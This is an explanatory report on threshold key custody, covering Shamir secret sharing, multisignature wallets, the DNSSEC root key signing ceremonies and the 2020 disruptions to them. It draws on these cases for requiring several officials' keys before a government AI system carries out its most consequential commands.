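# Threshold key custody failures in the DNSSEC root and multisignature wallets, and their lessons for authorizing government AI

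## Threshold keys and the two ways they fail

A threshold rule allows a protected action only when enough people agree to it. Under an m-of-n threshold, any m of the n keys can authorize the action, and a group of key holders that meets the threshold is called a quorum. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, compare the arrangement to a nuclear submarine on which the captain and the first officer must both authorize a launch. Two uses of threshold rules have left an unusually full public record, one protecting the key that anchors the internet's naming system and the other protecting shared cryptocurrency wallets.

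A single key can be lost or stolen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes this as a storage problem. A key kept in one well-guarded place is as secret as it can be, but a computer breakdown or a sudden death can make it permanently inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places removes that danger but gives a thief more places to look. A threshold scheme tries to provide some of both protections.

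### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the rulebook for US federal agencies, each signatory has a private key, which makes signatures and must stay secret, and a public key, which anybody can use to check them. If someone alters the message after signing, the check fails. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the message is intact and was signed with the private key.

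The step from the key to a person is weaker because it depends on the key having stayed secret. The key holder is the person or organization the key formally belongs to, and the controller is whoever can actually make it sign. They are usually the same, but a signature looks identical when they are not. A signature also does not show whether the signer understood the message.

### Three ways to require several people

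The most direct method gives each person a complete key and has a program count signatures. The program stores a list of n public keys and the number m. When a request arrives, it checks the attached signatures against the list and acts if at least m different keys have signed. A cryptocurrency account that works this way is called a multisignature wallet, or multisig. Andresen (2011), in *M-of-N Standard Transactions*, proposed making the m-of-n rule a standard type of Bitcoin transaction. One of the proposal's examples is a 2-of-2 wallet in which the owner's computer, which a thief may already control, supplies one signature and a separate protection service supplies the other. Multisig can also be used for escrow, where a buyer, a seller and an agent each hold one key under a 2-of-3 rule. If the buyer and seller disagree, the agent's signature decides where the money goes.

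Multisig leaves a record of which keys signed, which helps investigators. But the verifier must be able to count valid signatures against the threshold. Much existing software can check only one signature against one public key, so the threshold has to be built into the key itself.

In secret sharing, a dealer splits one key into n pieces, called key shares, and any m of them can restore it. Shamir started from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must face at least one lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme avoids this by using geometry instead of padlocks.

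In a 2-of-n threshold scheme, each share is a point on a straight line, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7. The dealer chooses a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line y = 7 + 3x. The first holder gets the point (1, 10), the second gets (2, 13), the third gets (3, 16), and so on for any number of holders. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can trace it back to x = 0 and find the key. A holder with only (1, 10) knows no more about the key than someone with no share, because that point fits equally well with a key of 7 and a slope of 3, a key of 2 and a slope of 8, or a key of 9 and a slope of 1.

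Real schemes use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that values wrap around like the hours on a clock. Every candidate key is then exactly as likely as every other, and Shamir could prove that m − 1 shares reveal nothing at all about the key. For a 3-of-n threshold the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. In general the curve is

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹,

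where a₀ is the key and the dealer picks the other coefficients at random. The dealer can later choose a new curve through the same key and hand out fresh shares, after which a thief cannot combine an old share with a new one. The shares need not go out evenly either. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so that under a threshold of three the president can sign alone. A rule that asks for three shares does not necessarily ask for three people.

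Shamir's main example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards, and a machine rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the temporary copy. Shamir pointed out that the machine stores no secret and so needs no protection against inspection. But the whole key exists inside it for a moment, and altered software could keep a copy, so the machine must be protected against tampering.

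*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as a joint computation that does the work of an ordinary cryptographic operation without bringing the key together in any one place. RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how a threshold signature is possible. An RSA signature on a message M (first condensed into a number) is Mᵈ modulo N, where d is the private key and N is public. Suppose three holders have the numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃, which add up to d. Each raises M to the power of their own number and shares only the result. Multiplying the three results modulo N gives M to the power d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which is the ordinary signature, without anyone reassembling d.

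This simple version needs all three holders; versions in which any m of n holders suffice need more complex mathematics. The key need not exist whole, even at the start. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the trustees who guard the decryption keys of electronic elections, describes systems in which each trustee generates a secret number alone. The election's key is the sum of those numbers, and no one ever computes it.

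A threshold signature looks like any other signature, so it works with software that wasn't designed for threshold schemes. It also means the verifier cannot tell which key holders took part. NIST, the US standards institute, is still collecting designs and has not chosen one. It issued its call for submissions in January 2026 and scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October of that year.

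### Safety failure and lockout

Whichever method an organization chooses, the threshold can fail in two ways. In a safety failure, the action happens even though no legitimate quorum intended it. In a lockout, also called a liveness failure, the action cannot happen because nobody can assemble a legitimate quorum. A lockout may last a day if a holder is ill, or forever if the keys no longer exist.

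Under an m-of-n rule, m stolen keys cause a safety failure. "Stolen" here means that an attacker can make the key sign, whether or not the holder still can. A lockout begins once n − m + 1 keys are lost, because fewer than m usable keys remain. A 2-of-3 rule therefore fails after two thefts or two losses. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a thief needs all three keys, but one loss locks everybody out. The number of thefts and the number of losses needed to cause a failure always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed set of keys, raising one number by one lowers the other by one. Raising both requires more keys. Shamir recommended n = 2m − 1 (2-of-3, 3-of-5, 4-of-7), which makes the two numbers equal.

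Probabilities follow if every key faces the same risks and the keys fail independently of one another. Let s be the chance that a thief gets a given key and ℓ the chance that its holder loses it. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to pick i keys out of n. Then

P(safety failure) = Σ C(n, i) · sⁱ · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to n

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, j) · ℓʲ · (1 − ℓ)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from n − m + 1 to n

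If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, a 3-of-3 scheme locks out its holders 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³), because losing any one key is enough. A 2-of-3 scheme locks them out only if exactly two keys are lost (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%) or all three are (0.05³ = 0.0125%), which together happens about 0.7% of the time. If each key instead has a 5% chance of being stolen, the 3-of-3 scheme is safer. A thief gets the three keys it requires 0.0125% of the time, but gets at least two, enough for the 2-of-3 scheme, about 0.7% of the time.

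| Rule | Stolen keys for a safety failure | Chance at 5% per key | Lost keys for a lockout | Chance at 5% per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 3 | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0.0125% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4-of-6 | 4 | 0.009% | 3 | 0.22% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 reduces the chance of lockout by 13.5 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.7 points. At these rates, 3-of-3 is the better rule only if a theft is more than 19 times as bad as a lockout. For a wallet the two are about equally bad, since the owner loses the money either way, so 2-of-3 is clearly better. The stricter rule may be right for an action that would be catastrophic if the wrong people authorized it but only inconvenient to delay.

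Backups only partly avoid the trade-off between losing keys and having them stolen. Benaloh and colleagues observe that an election which needs every trustee's key is more fragile than one with a single key, because any one loss stops the count. Copies fix this, but each copy is something else to steal. As a compromise, they describe three trustees sitting at a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the neighbour on the left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, so the copies have turned a 3-of-3 rule into a 2-of-3 rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery for cryptocurrency and financial technology, accordingly requires the recovery process to be safe too, meaning that an outsider must not be able to trigger it, or use it to rebuild a secret or move the assets.

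### Choosing the threshold

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) treats both dangers together. In its model, a key may be safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and an attacker can use it) or stolen outright (only the attacker can), and a wallet fails if the owner cannot sign or an attacker can. If each key has a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of a leak, a 2-of-3 wallet fails 1.45% of the time, which is the sum of the two 0.7% entries in the table before rounding. At the same rates, a single key, a 1-of-2 wallet and a 2-of-2 wallet all fail 10% of the time, so adding only a second key doesn't help. If each key also has a 1% chance of outright theft, two keys are slightly worse than one, failing 11.9% of the time against 11%.

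Eyal found that 2-of-3 is the best rule for three keys over a wide range of conditions in which loss and leaks are about equally likely. If loss is much more likely than leaks, any one key should suffice, and if leaks are much more likely, the wallet should require all three. We do not know which of these conditions real users face. Eyal called studies of how often people lose or leak keys "critically missing", and the 5% above is only an illustration.

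Ray and Saraswathi looked for the best threshold as a fraction, τ = m/n. If V is the value of the wallet, p(τ) the chance that the owner can meet the threshold and q(τ) the chance that an attacker can, the owner's expected loss is

(V/2) · p(τ) · q(τ) + V · (1 − p(τ)).

The half is there because, when both the owner and the attacker can sign, the model assumes each has an even chance of getting to the money first. Eyal counts that case as a complete failure, reasoning that a thief would pay almost the whole sum in transaction fees to win the race. With p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, the loss is smallest at τ = √(1/a − 1/b), if b is larger than a and the result is at most 1. Here a measures how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner, and b how quickly it shuts out the attacker. Engraving a key on fireproof titanium lowers a, and moving it from paper to a dedicated device raises b.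 Either change raises the best threshold, though one might expect better-protected keys to justify a laxer rule.

The direction of that result is more useful than the number. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fraction is the same, and leave the difference to later research. By the binomial formulas, if each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, 4-of-6 has less than a third of the lockouts of 2-of-3 and roughly one eightieth of the thefts.

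Both binomial formulas hold only for independent keys. Eyal also assumes independence, but notes that two keys in one place, or two employees who defect together, would break it. The nominal threshold, which is the m-of-n written in the rules or the code, can therefore differ from the effective threshold, which is the smallest number of independent controllers who can together cause the protected action.

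### What the keys protect

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address a computer needs to connect. A small file at the top of the system, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .org. Those servers point to the ones for example.org, which supply the address. A resolver, the program that looks up names for users, follows these referrals. DNS originally gave the resolver no reliable way to tell a true answer from a forged one, so an attacker who slipped in a false reply could send a bank's customers to a copy of its website.

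DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures to DNS answers. Each participating zone signs its records, and the zone above it publishes a signed fingerprint of the lower zone's key. A resolver can check example.org against .org, and .org against the root. No zone is above the root, so resolvers keep their own copy of its public key. The matching private key, called the root key or key-signing key (KSK), signs the keys that sign the root zone. Someone who stole it and could also deliver false replies to a resolver could forge the answer for any name. If nobody could use it, its signatures would eventually expire, and resolvers that check them would reject genuine answers.

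Threshold keys also protect money in many blockchain bridges. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in step without a central operator, and programs on it can hold funds and pay them out. Such a program ordinarily cannot check what happens on another blockchain. A bridge lets a user deposit coins with a program on one chain and receive an equal number of claims on another. The user surrenders the claims to get the coins back. In many bridges, the program holding the deposits receives notice of the surrender only through a message signed by m of n appointed operators, each with their own key. Anyone who can obtain signatures from m of those keys can empty the pool without surrendering any claims. The Ronin bridge required five of nine signatures, and one company was in a position to produce all five.

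An unlawful order has traditionally needed many soldiers or civil servants to carry it out, and any of them could refuse. The proposals for government AI respond to the worry that an AI system that replaced these people might obey whoever held the right credentials. Requiring several officials' keys for the most consequential commands would restore some of those chances to refuse, and would prevent one official, or a thief with one official's key, from issuing such a command alone.

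## How the DNS root key is held and used

The root key (KSK) signs one short list of the public keys that resolvers need to check the root zone. The list includes the public half of the zone-signing key (ZSK), which signs everything else in the zone. A resolver checks the list's signature with its own copy of the KSK's public half, then uses the ZSK's public half to check other records, such as the one that authenticates .org's key.

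### Two keys, two operators

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the key using ICANN's staff and buildings, and publishes its rules and records under the older name IANA. Verisign, the US company that also runs .com, holds the zone-signing key.

The division matches the two organizations' other duties. According to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), PTI receives and checks requests to change the root zone, and Verisign makes the changes. Verisign used to do this under an agreement with the US government and now does it under a contract with ICANN. Verisign signs the zone every day (Wessels, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, 2025), so its key must always be available. ICANN needs the root key only about four times a year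 and can lock it away in between.

Having two keys also makes the zone-signing key, which is more exposed, easier to replace. If it leaks, ICANN can sign a new list without it, and resolvers pick up the new list automatically. If the root key leaks or disappears, every resolver that checks signatures needs a new public key, and a resolver whose operator misses the change stops working. ICANN's plan for a lost root key gives operators at least 30 days to make the change.

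Either key alone is enough to forge records, so the split does not amount to a 2-of-2 rule. A thief with the root key could put a different zone-signing key on the list, sign the list and then forge any record. A thief with only Verisign's key could forge records for as long as a signed list naming that key remained valid. ICANN bars anyone with a role in access to one key from having a role in access to the other, which prevents one corrupt employee from reaching both. But nothing at Verisign would stop someone who could use the root key, so the safeguards have to be in ICANN's buildings.

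### Rooms, safes and roles

ICANN has two key management facilities, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. Each has hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it only when activated. The HSMs at each site hold the complete root key, so either site can take over if the other is lost.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each facility into seven tiers of access. Tiers 1 to 3 lead from the street to the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is the safe room, a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room. It contains two safes, which make up tier 6. The equipment safe holds the HSMs and the backup copies of the root key, and the credentials safe holds safe deposit boxes. Tier 7 consists of the HSMs and the safe deposit boxes. Entering or staying in either the ceremony room or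 the safe room requires two authorized people.

Each deposit box belongs to a crypto officer, a community volunteer whose smart card is one of those needed to activate the HSM. The card is kept in the box in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. The lock takes two keys. A staff member holds the guard key, which fits every box at that facility. The officer takes home the tenant key, a metal key that fits only that officer's box.

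| Role | Who fills it | Needed for signing | What the role controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | ICANN or PTI staff | 1 | Entry to both rooms, together with a witness; the guard key; the running of the ceremony |
| Internal witness | ICANN or PTI staff | 2 | Entry to both rooms, together with an administrator; attests that the ceremony followed the script |
| Controller of the equipment safe | ICANN or PTI staff | 1 of 2 | The combination of the safe with the HSMs |
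| Controller of the credentials safe | ICANN or PTI staff | 1 of 2 | The combination of the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | Outside volunteers | 3 of 7 | One tenant key each |
| System administrator | ICANN or PTI staff | 1 | Entry to the ceremony room only, together with a witness; repairs; the codes for programming the door and alarm systems |

These minimums add up to nine people. ICANN's practice statement gives seven, because it counts only one internal witness and leaves out the system administrator. Both counts include only three people from outside ICANN.

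### A signing ceremony from start to finish

ICANN signs for one calendar quarter at a time and must hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter starts. It divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a separate list of keys for each. A signature lasts 21 days, so each list remains valid for about 11 days after its slot ends. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* records that Culpeper hosted the April 2026 ceremony. El Segundo hosted the next one in August.

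Verisign starts the process a month or two before the ceremony by compiling the coming quarter's lists in a file called the key signing request and sending it to ICANN, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's security staff compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compare it with Verisign's by phone or another separate channel. Verisign can stop the process by withholding the file, and ICANN's staff can stop it by rejecting a file whose hash does not match. The same staff write the ceremony's script, which ICANN publishes in advance.

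On the day of the ceremony, an internal witness can open the ceremony room with either the ceremony administrator or the system administrator, but can open the safe room only with the ceremony administrator. Without an internal witness, nobody could enter either room. If the ceremony administrator refused to take part, nobody could enter the safe room unless another ceremony administrator stepped in. The safe controllers, crypto officers, auditors and guests enter under escort. Anyone else can watch the live broadcast, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* also offers members of the public a small number of places in the room.

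One controller opens the equipment safe and another opens the credentials safe. Two people know each combination, so a safe would stay shut only if both of them refused or were absent. The administrator then goes from box to box with the officers, and each officer takes out a sealed bag. The administrator could stop the ceremony at once by withholding the guard key, but an officer who withheld a tenant key would remove only one card. Five of the seven officers would have to do so to leave fewer than the three cards needed. ICANN could then move to the other facility, where seven different officers have the keys, so an effective boycott would need five officers at each facility, or ten of the fourteen.

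Activating the HSM takes three officers' cards, inserted one after another, and a PIN if the device requires one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets the PIN at 11223344 for every card. Anyone with an HSM and three cards could therefore activate it, so protection depends entirely on custody of the hardware. At least three officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active. If only three attend, any one of them can force the staff to stop by leaving.

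The staff now load Verisign's request from a portable drive. A Verisign representative, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, reads out the hash so everyone can compare it with the one computed in the room. Alternatively, the signing program can check that the request follows from the previous one. If something unexpected happens, the ceremony administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness. The officers have no formal vote, but they can leave.

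Signing takes up little of a ceremony. The El Segundo ceremony of 12 August 2026 started at 1 p.m., and the first signing run began about two hours later, according to the logs on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*. Three more runs began within the next 16 minutes. ICANN was replacing the root key, so it signed one set of lists for the next stage of the change and three more in case the change had to be postponed or reversed.

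The staff export the signed lists and shut the HSM down. Officers' cards can also perform the shutdown, and ICANN prefers to use cards that were not needed for activation. The volunteers suggested this practice to check that the spare cards still work. All the cards and equipment then go into new signed and numbered bags and back into the safes before anybody may leave.

For the August ceremony, ICANN published the script with the administrator's annotations, recordings from three audit cameras, and the logs of the signing computer and the HSM. It also published the computer's operating system so that outsiders can examine the software. Earlier, after ICANN had replaced the system disc, a participant took the old one home and later reported, in an account for the Internet Society, that its checksum matched the one in the record of ceremony 7. The match confirmed that it was the recorded disc,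 though a checksum cannot show that the software is harmless.

Verisign receives the signed lists and publishes each one when its slot arrives. The lists are pre-signed authorizations, so once Verisign has them, the officers have no further say for that quarter. Under ICANN's policy, the root key may sign only these lists and proofs that ICANN holds the key, and no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. If ICANN has reason to fear that it cannot hold the next ceremony, it may sign further ahead, but it must keep the extra signatures locked away until they come within the 180 days.

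### The crypto officers

Crypto officers are volunteers from the technical community, and none of them may work for PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, sound judgment and an understanding of the domain name system as qualifications, and IANA also seeks officers from a wide range of countries and cultures. Candidates submit a statement of interest. When a place falls vacant, PTI reviews the statements on file, arranges background checks and appoints successful candidates to the role or adds them to a pool of backups. Officers receive no salary, but they can request airfare, accommodation and a stipend when they attend key ceremonies.

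The fourteen officers come from thirteen countries, and only one is from the United States, according to the current list on IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* page. Eleven took up the role in 2022 or later. The longest-serving, Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius, has been an officer since the first root key was generated in 2010.

ICANN's side chooses the officers and can remove them. PTI may dismiss an officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year, and may retire anyone who has served for more than five years. It retires at most one officer per ceremony, normally the one who has served longest. Each facility hosts about two ceremonies a year, so replacing three of its seven officers through compulsory retirement would take more than a year and would happen in public. This makes it hard to fill a quorum quickly with favored officers. The officers are still less independent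 than elected inspectors would be, because the organization they watch selects them.

A departing officer hands over to a successor at a ceremony. The departing officer and the administrator open the box, both officers verify the contents, and the successor receives two keys to a new lock or to a vacant box. If an officer has lost the tenant key, the staff force the box open, check the contents and replace the lock.

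Officers have no contractual duty to attend ceremonies. IANA asks them in *Trusted Community Representative Roles* to attend once or twice a year and to keep their passports and visas valid, so that they can reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after it is announced.

### The recovery key share holders

A separate group of seven volunteers protects the backups. The copies of the root key in the equipment safes are encrypted, and the key that decrypts them is split into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. ICANN has recently moved to a new make of HSM, which protects its backups with a different kind of key, but IANA's 2025 policy sets a 5-of-7 threshold for both makes. For the new make, ICANN's practice statement lets crypto officers fill the volunteers' role as well.

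Unlike the crypto officers, the recovery key share holders keep their smart cards themselves, in sealed bags in a bank deposit box or somewhere similarly secure. Every year they send evidence that they still have the cards, and every five years they bring them to a ceremony for testing or replacement.

ICANN would need the shares only if every HSM had failed and an encrypted backup had survived. If one HSM fails, the staff can copy the root key from a working one. If every HSM and backup is lost, the shares are useless because there is nothing left to decrypt. In that case, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) calls for a new root key, and resolver operators around the world would have to install its public half.

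The higher threshold makes it harder to steal enough shares to recover the key, but easier to lose too many. Five share holders who conspired would still need a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and a controller of the equipment safe to reach a backup. If three shares were lost, the remaining four could not decrypt one. As long as one HSM works, ICANN can repair such a loss by generating a new backup key and giving out seven new shares, although all seven holders have to attend. The loss becomes serious only if all the HSMs fail before the new shares exist, and the yearly check makes that less likely.

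The root key has 21 active volunteers (14 crypto officers and 7 recovery key share holders) and 12 backup volunteers, none of whom holds the key or a piece of it. The officers have keys to metal boxes, and the share holders have pieces of a key that decrypts a backup. None of these people can switch the internet off or restart it. Even if ICANN could no longer sign at all, resolvers that do not check signatures would keep working as before. The popular but mistaken story that seven people hold the keys to the internet may come from the seven officers at each facility, the seven share holders, or the minimum of seven people needed to use the hardware.

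### What the 3-of-7 rule prevents

The officers cannot misuse the root key by themselves, even if all fourteen conspire. They need an escort to enter the building and the guard key to unlock a box, and they cannot open the safes. The rule keeps a small group of staff from signing something extra during an ordinary ceremony unless at least three outsiders are in the room. It also lets a facility sign when four of its officers are unavailable.

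A group of staff acting outside a ceremony, however, could sign without the officers. The HSMs and the cards are in the same cage, in a building that ICANN runs, and the officers can withhold only their metal keys. If too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's disaster recovery procedure requires staff to drill the boxes and film the event, but the drilling doesn't depend on the filming. Once the cards were out, a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and one controller for each safe would have everything they needed to sign, because the PIN is public. IANA's key management procedure also allows staff to force a safe when its combination is lost. Forcing the safes would reduce the number of people needed, but it would take more time and cause more noise and damage.

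ICANN estimates in its practice statement that the chance of finding enough colluders is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The arithmetic works if two people could fill each of the four staff positions. The chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance of this in all four positions is 0.0975⁴, about 1 in 11,000. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%. Multiplying the staff and officer probabilities gives about 1 in 2.9 million.

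If the staff drill the boxes open, the officers' 0.38% no longer applies and the figure goes back to 1 in 11,000. That still assumes that four people with the same employer would decide independently whether to take part. The practice statement gives no evidence for the 5% either, so these numbers are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting a theft.

The officers guard against misuse by ICANN's own staff mainly by raising the risk of discovery. A drilled lock is easy to see, and an officer who finds a torn bag, or one with the wrong number, will know that someone has opened the box. The access system records entries, and cameras film them. Staff review the logs after every ceremony and keep them for at least ten years. Independent auditors, who are not allowed any part in controlling the key, examine whether ICANN follows its rules. IANA's key management policy describes "undetected"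 theft, tampering or unauthorized use of the root key as "completely unacceptable", and the system is well suited to detecting such acts.

Detection works best during a ceremony, when outsiders are in the room and the broadcast is live. Between ceremonies, it depends on cameras, alarms and logs managed by ICANN staff, and on seals that an officer may not see again for six months or more. Even at a ceremony, observers have to judge whether a departure from the script is innocent, and departures are common. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, a crypto officer described an April 2025 ceremony as the first without an exception since the officer took the role two years earlier.

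Misuse could also cause harm before anyone noticed. A conspirator who had signed a false list of keys could send it only to the resolvers of one bank or government, and those resolvers would accept it automatically. The false list would be damning evidence, because the root key has so few legitimate uses, but only if someone kept a copy and compared it with ICANN's records.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a plan from before the root key existed, proposed a stronger rule. It would have divided the operator's job among two or more organizations, each with a share of the root key itself. If the threshold had been at least two, no single organization could have signed by opening its own safes, whatever tools it had. Under the system ICANN adopted, the outsiders control access to cards in ICANN's building, and the whole key is inside ICANN's machines.

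The stronger rule would have increased the risk of lockout. If outside organizations had real shares and too many of them became unreachable, drilling open a safe deposit box would not recover the missing shares, and the root's signatures would eventually expire. ICANN's arrangement avoids this because the staff can go on signing without any of the officers. In an emergency, its practice statement allows departures from the normal controls if the operator's own management consents and the staff document and announce them. The officers must be told, but they do not have to agree.

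## When the root ceremony could not go ahead

In 2020, ICANN twice could not hold a root key ceremony in the normal way. A safe failed to open in February, and the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home in April. Neither problem interrupted DNSSEC, because Verisign already had enough signed lists to publish for the next several weeks.

### The jammed safe

ICANN had scheduled its 40th ceremony for 12 February at El Segundo, to sign the lists of keys for April to June. The manufacturer was ending support for the locks on both safes, so staff planned to replace them before the ceremony. They replaced one lock without trouble, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the crypto officers. On 11 February the lock on the other safe, which held the HSMs, accepted the correct combination but did not retract its bolt.

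That evening Kim Davies (2020), who runs IANA, announced the first postponement in ten years of ceremonies in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*. In a later talk, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies said staff had not known whether the lock had broken or the safe's controller had made a mistake. These locks are awkward to operate even when they work, and repeated errors lengthen the wait before the next attempt. Nobody could see inside, and drilling might set off the anti-tampering defences in both the lock and the safe.

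*Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) reported that staff briefed the officers on 12 February and booked the repair for Friday the 14th. They expected the drilling to take a few hours, but it took a locksmith about 20 hours over two days, partly because unusual materials in the safe triggered the lock's defences. By the afternoon of Saturday 15 February, the safe was open and staff were fitting a new lock. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set the start for midnight UTC, or 4 p.m. in California. The ceremony went ahead that evening, about three days late.

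Enough officers had come to El Segundo to satisfy the 3-of-7 rule, but a lock, which the rule does not cover, stopped the ceremony. As a hypothetical example, if each of the seven officers independently has a 20% chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three will turn up about 0.5% of the time. If the lock fails 1% of the time, it is about twice as likely as a shortage of officers to stop the ceremony, and recruiting more officers will not reduce the risk of a lock failure. Davies (2020) explains in *Managing the trust anchor of the DNS against adversity* that a ceremony also depends on an access manager who works off site and has to grant entry to the room.

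The broken lock could still have caused a shortage of officers, who normally stay for the day of the ceremony and one spare day. APNIC's author and two others were able to stay longer, providing exactly the three officers the HSM requires.

ICANN's fallback was the replica facility in Culpeper, Virginia, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) listed as a possible venue. But the officers already in El Segundo had no keys to the deposit boxes there, and ICANN would have had to bring in at least three of the seven officers assigned to Culpeper. ICANN could also have signed the missing lists at the next scheduled Culpeper ceremony, but it would have had to bring that ceremony forward, because it was not due until after 1 April, when Verisign would need the lists.

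Few other blockages appear in public records. Davies said that before February 2020, staff had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony and had never needed the spare day. They had drilled open the deposit boxes of two officers who resigned, without delaying a ceremony. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) described the jam, and a reader then pointed to a video from November 2019 in which staff struggled to open a safe. Davies replied that the video showed a different lock and that these locks can take a few attempts.

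Davies also promised more openness about maintenance. When staff serviced both safes at Culpeper on 29 April 2026, IANA published the annotated scripts and the video. The staff did the work the day before a ceremony, as in 2020. This timing lets officers who have travelled for the ceremony watch, but it leaves only a day to repair a lock that fails.

### A ceremony without the officers

ICANN had planned the next ceremony for 23 April 2020 at Culpeper, to sign the lists for July to September, install a new HSM and replace two officers. By the end of March some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons or because their governments or employers restricted travel, and others could not get flights. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) told DNS operators that IANA was not confident of reaching a normal quorum. ICANN recruits officers from many countries to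 make collusion difficult, but Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from a pandemic.

On 16 April ICANN's board approved a ranked set of alternatives, which ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) sets out.

| Option | Arrangement | When to move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal ceremony at Culpeper on 23 April, with at least three officers | PTI's president lacks confidence that it can go ahead |
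| B | Ceremony at Culpeper on another date, with only US-based participants | ICANN's president lacks confidence in it, or it cannot happen by 8 May |
| C | Ceremony at El Segundo, with only people from the Los Angeles area | It cannot happen by 19 June, and the board agrees to move on |
| D | Stop signing the root zone | None; this is the last resort |

Only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and Option B required all three. Only two could attend on 23 April, so ICANN would have needed a date that suited all three, and one illness would then have left it without a quorum.

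Under option D, ICANN would have had to persuade resolver operators around the world to switch off signature checking at short notice. It could not expect to reach them all, and it foresaw a high risk of widespread outages and fatal damage to trust in DNSSEC. If ICANN had neither held a ceremony nor taken this step, signature checks would have begun to fail in July 2020. The signatures last 21 days, so the final list in stock would have expired around 11 July, leaving about three weeks for a campaign that started on 19 June.

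ICANN chose option C. The officers' smart cards were in their deposit boxes at El Segundo, and IANA had proposed that either the officers send in their metal keys or staff drill the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on the operators' mailing list that using the cards without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

Four of El Segundo's seven officers, one more than the minimum, each sent their key to a different ICANN employee in the Los Angeles area. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material and put it in a tamper-evident bag. According to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, the bags were to stay shut until the ceremony so the officers could check them on camera. Seven people attended in person, all ICANN or PTI staff. The officers watched on a private video call and could interrupt with questions or objections. The outside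 auditor also watched remotely.

The ceremony still used at least three officers' cards, but one organization's employees now had everything they needed to sign. An officer could object over the video link but could no longer stop the ceremony by leaving the room. The officers' real chance to refuse had come earlier, when ICANN asked for their keys. If five of the seven had declined, staff would have had to drill open the boxes that held the cards. Couriers were to return the keys afterwards, so this delegation had a definite end, unlike a similar one at the Ronin bridge.

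ICANN had designed both facilities so that staff could hold ceremonies alone in a disaster, but Davies acknowledged that it had not defined the exact conditions well. An internal ICANN committee revised the practice statement on 6 April, 17 days before the ceremony, to allow the new arrangements. ICANN consulted the officers, the auditor and Verisign, and its board reviewed the plan. Even so, the officers were there to watch ICANN, and ICANN was deciding how it could work without them when it already needed to.

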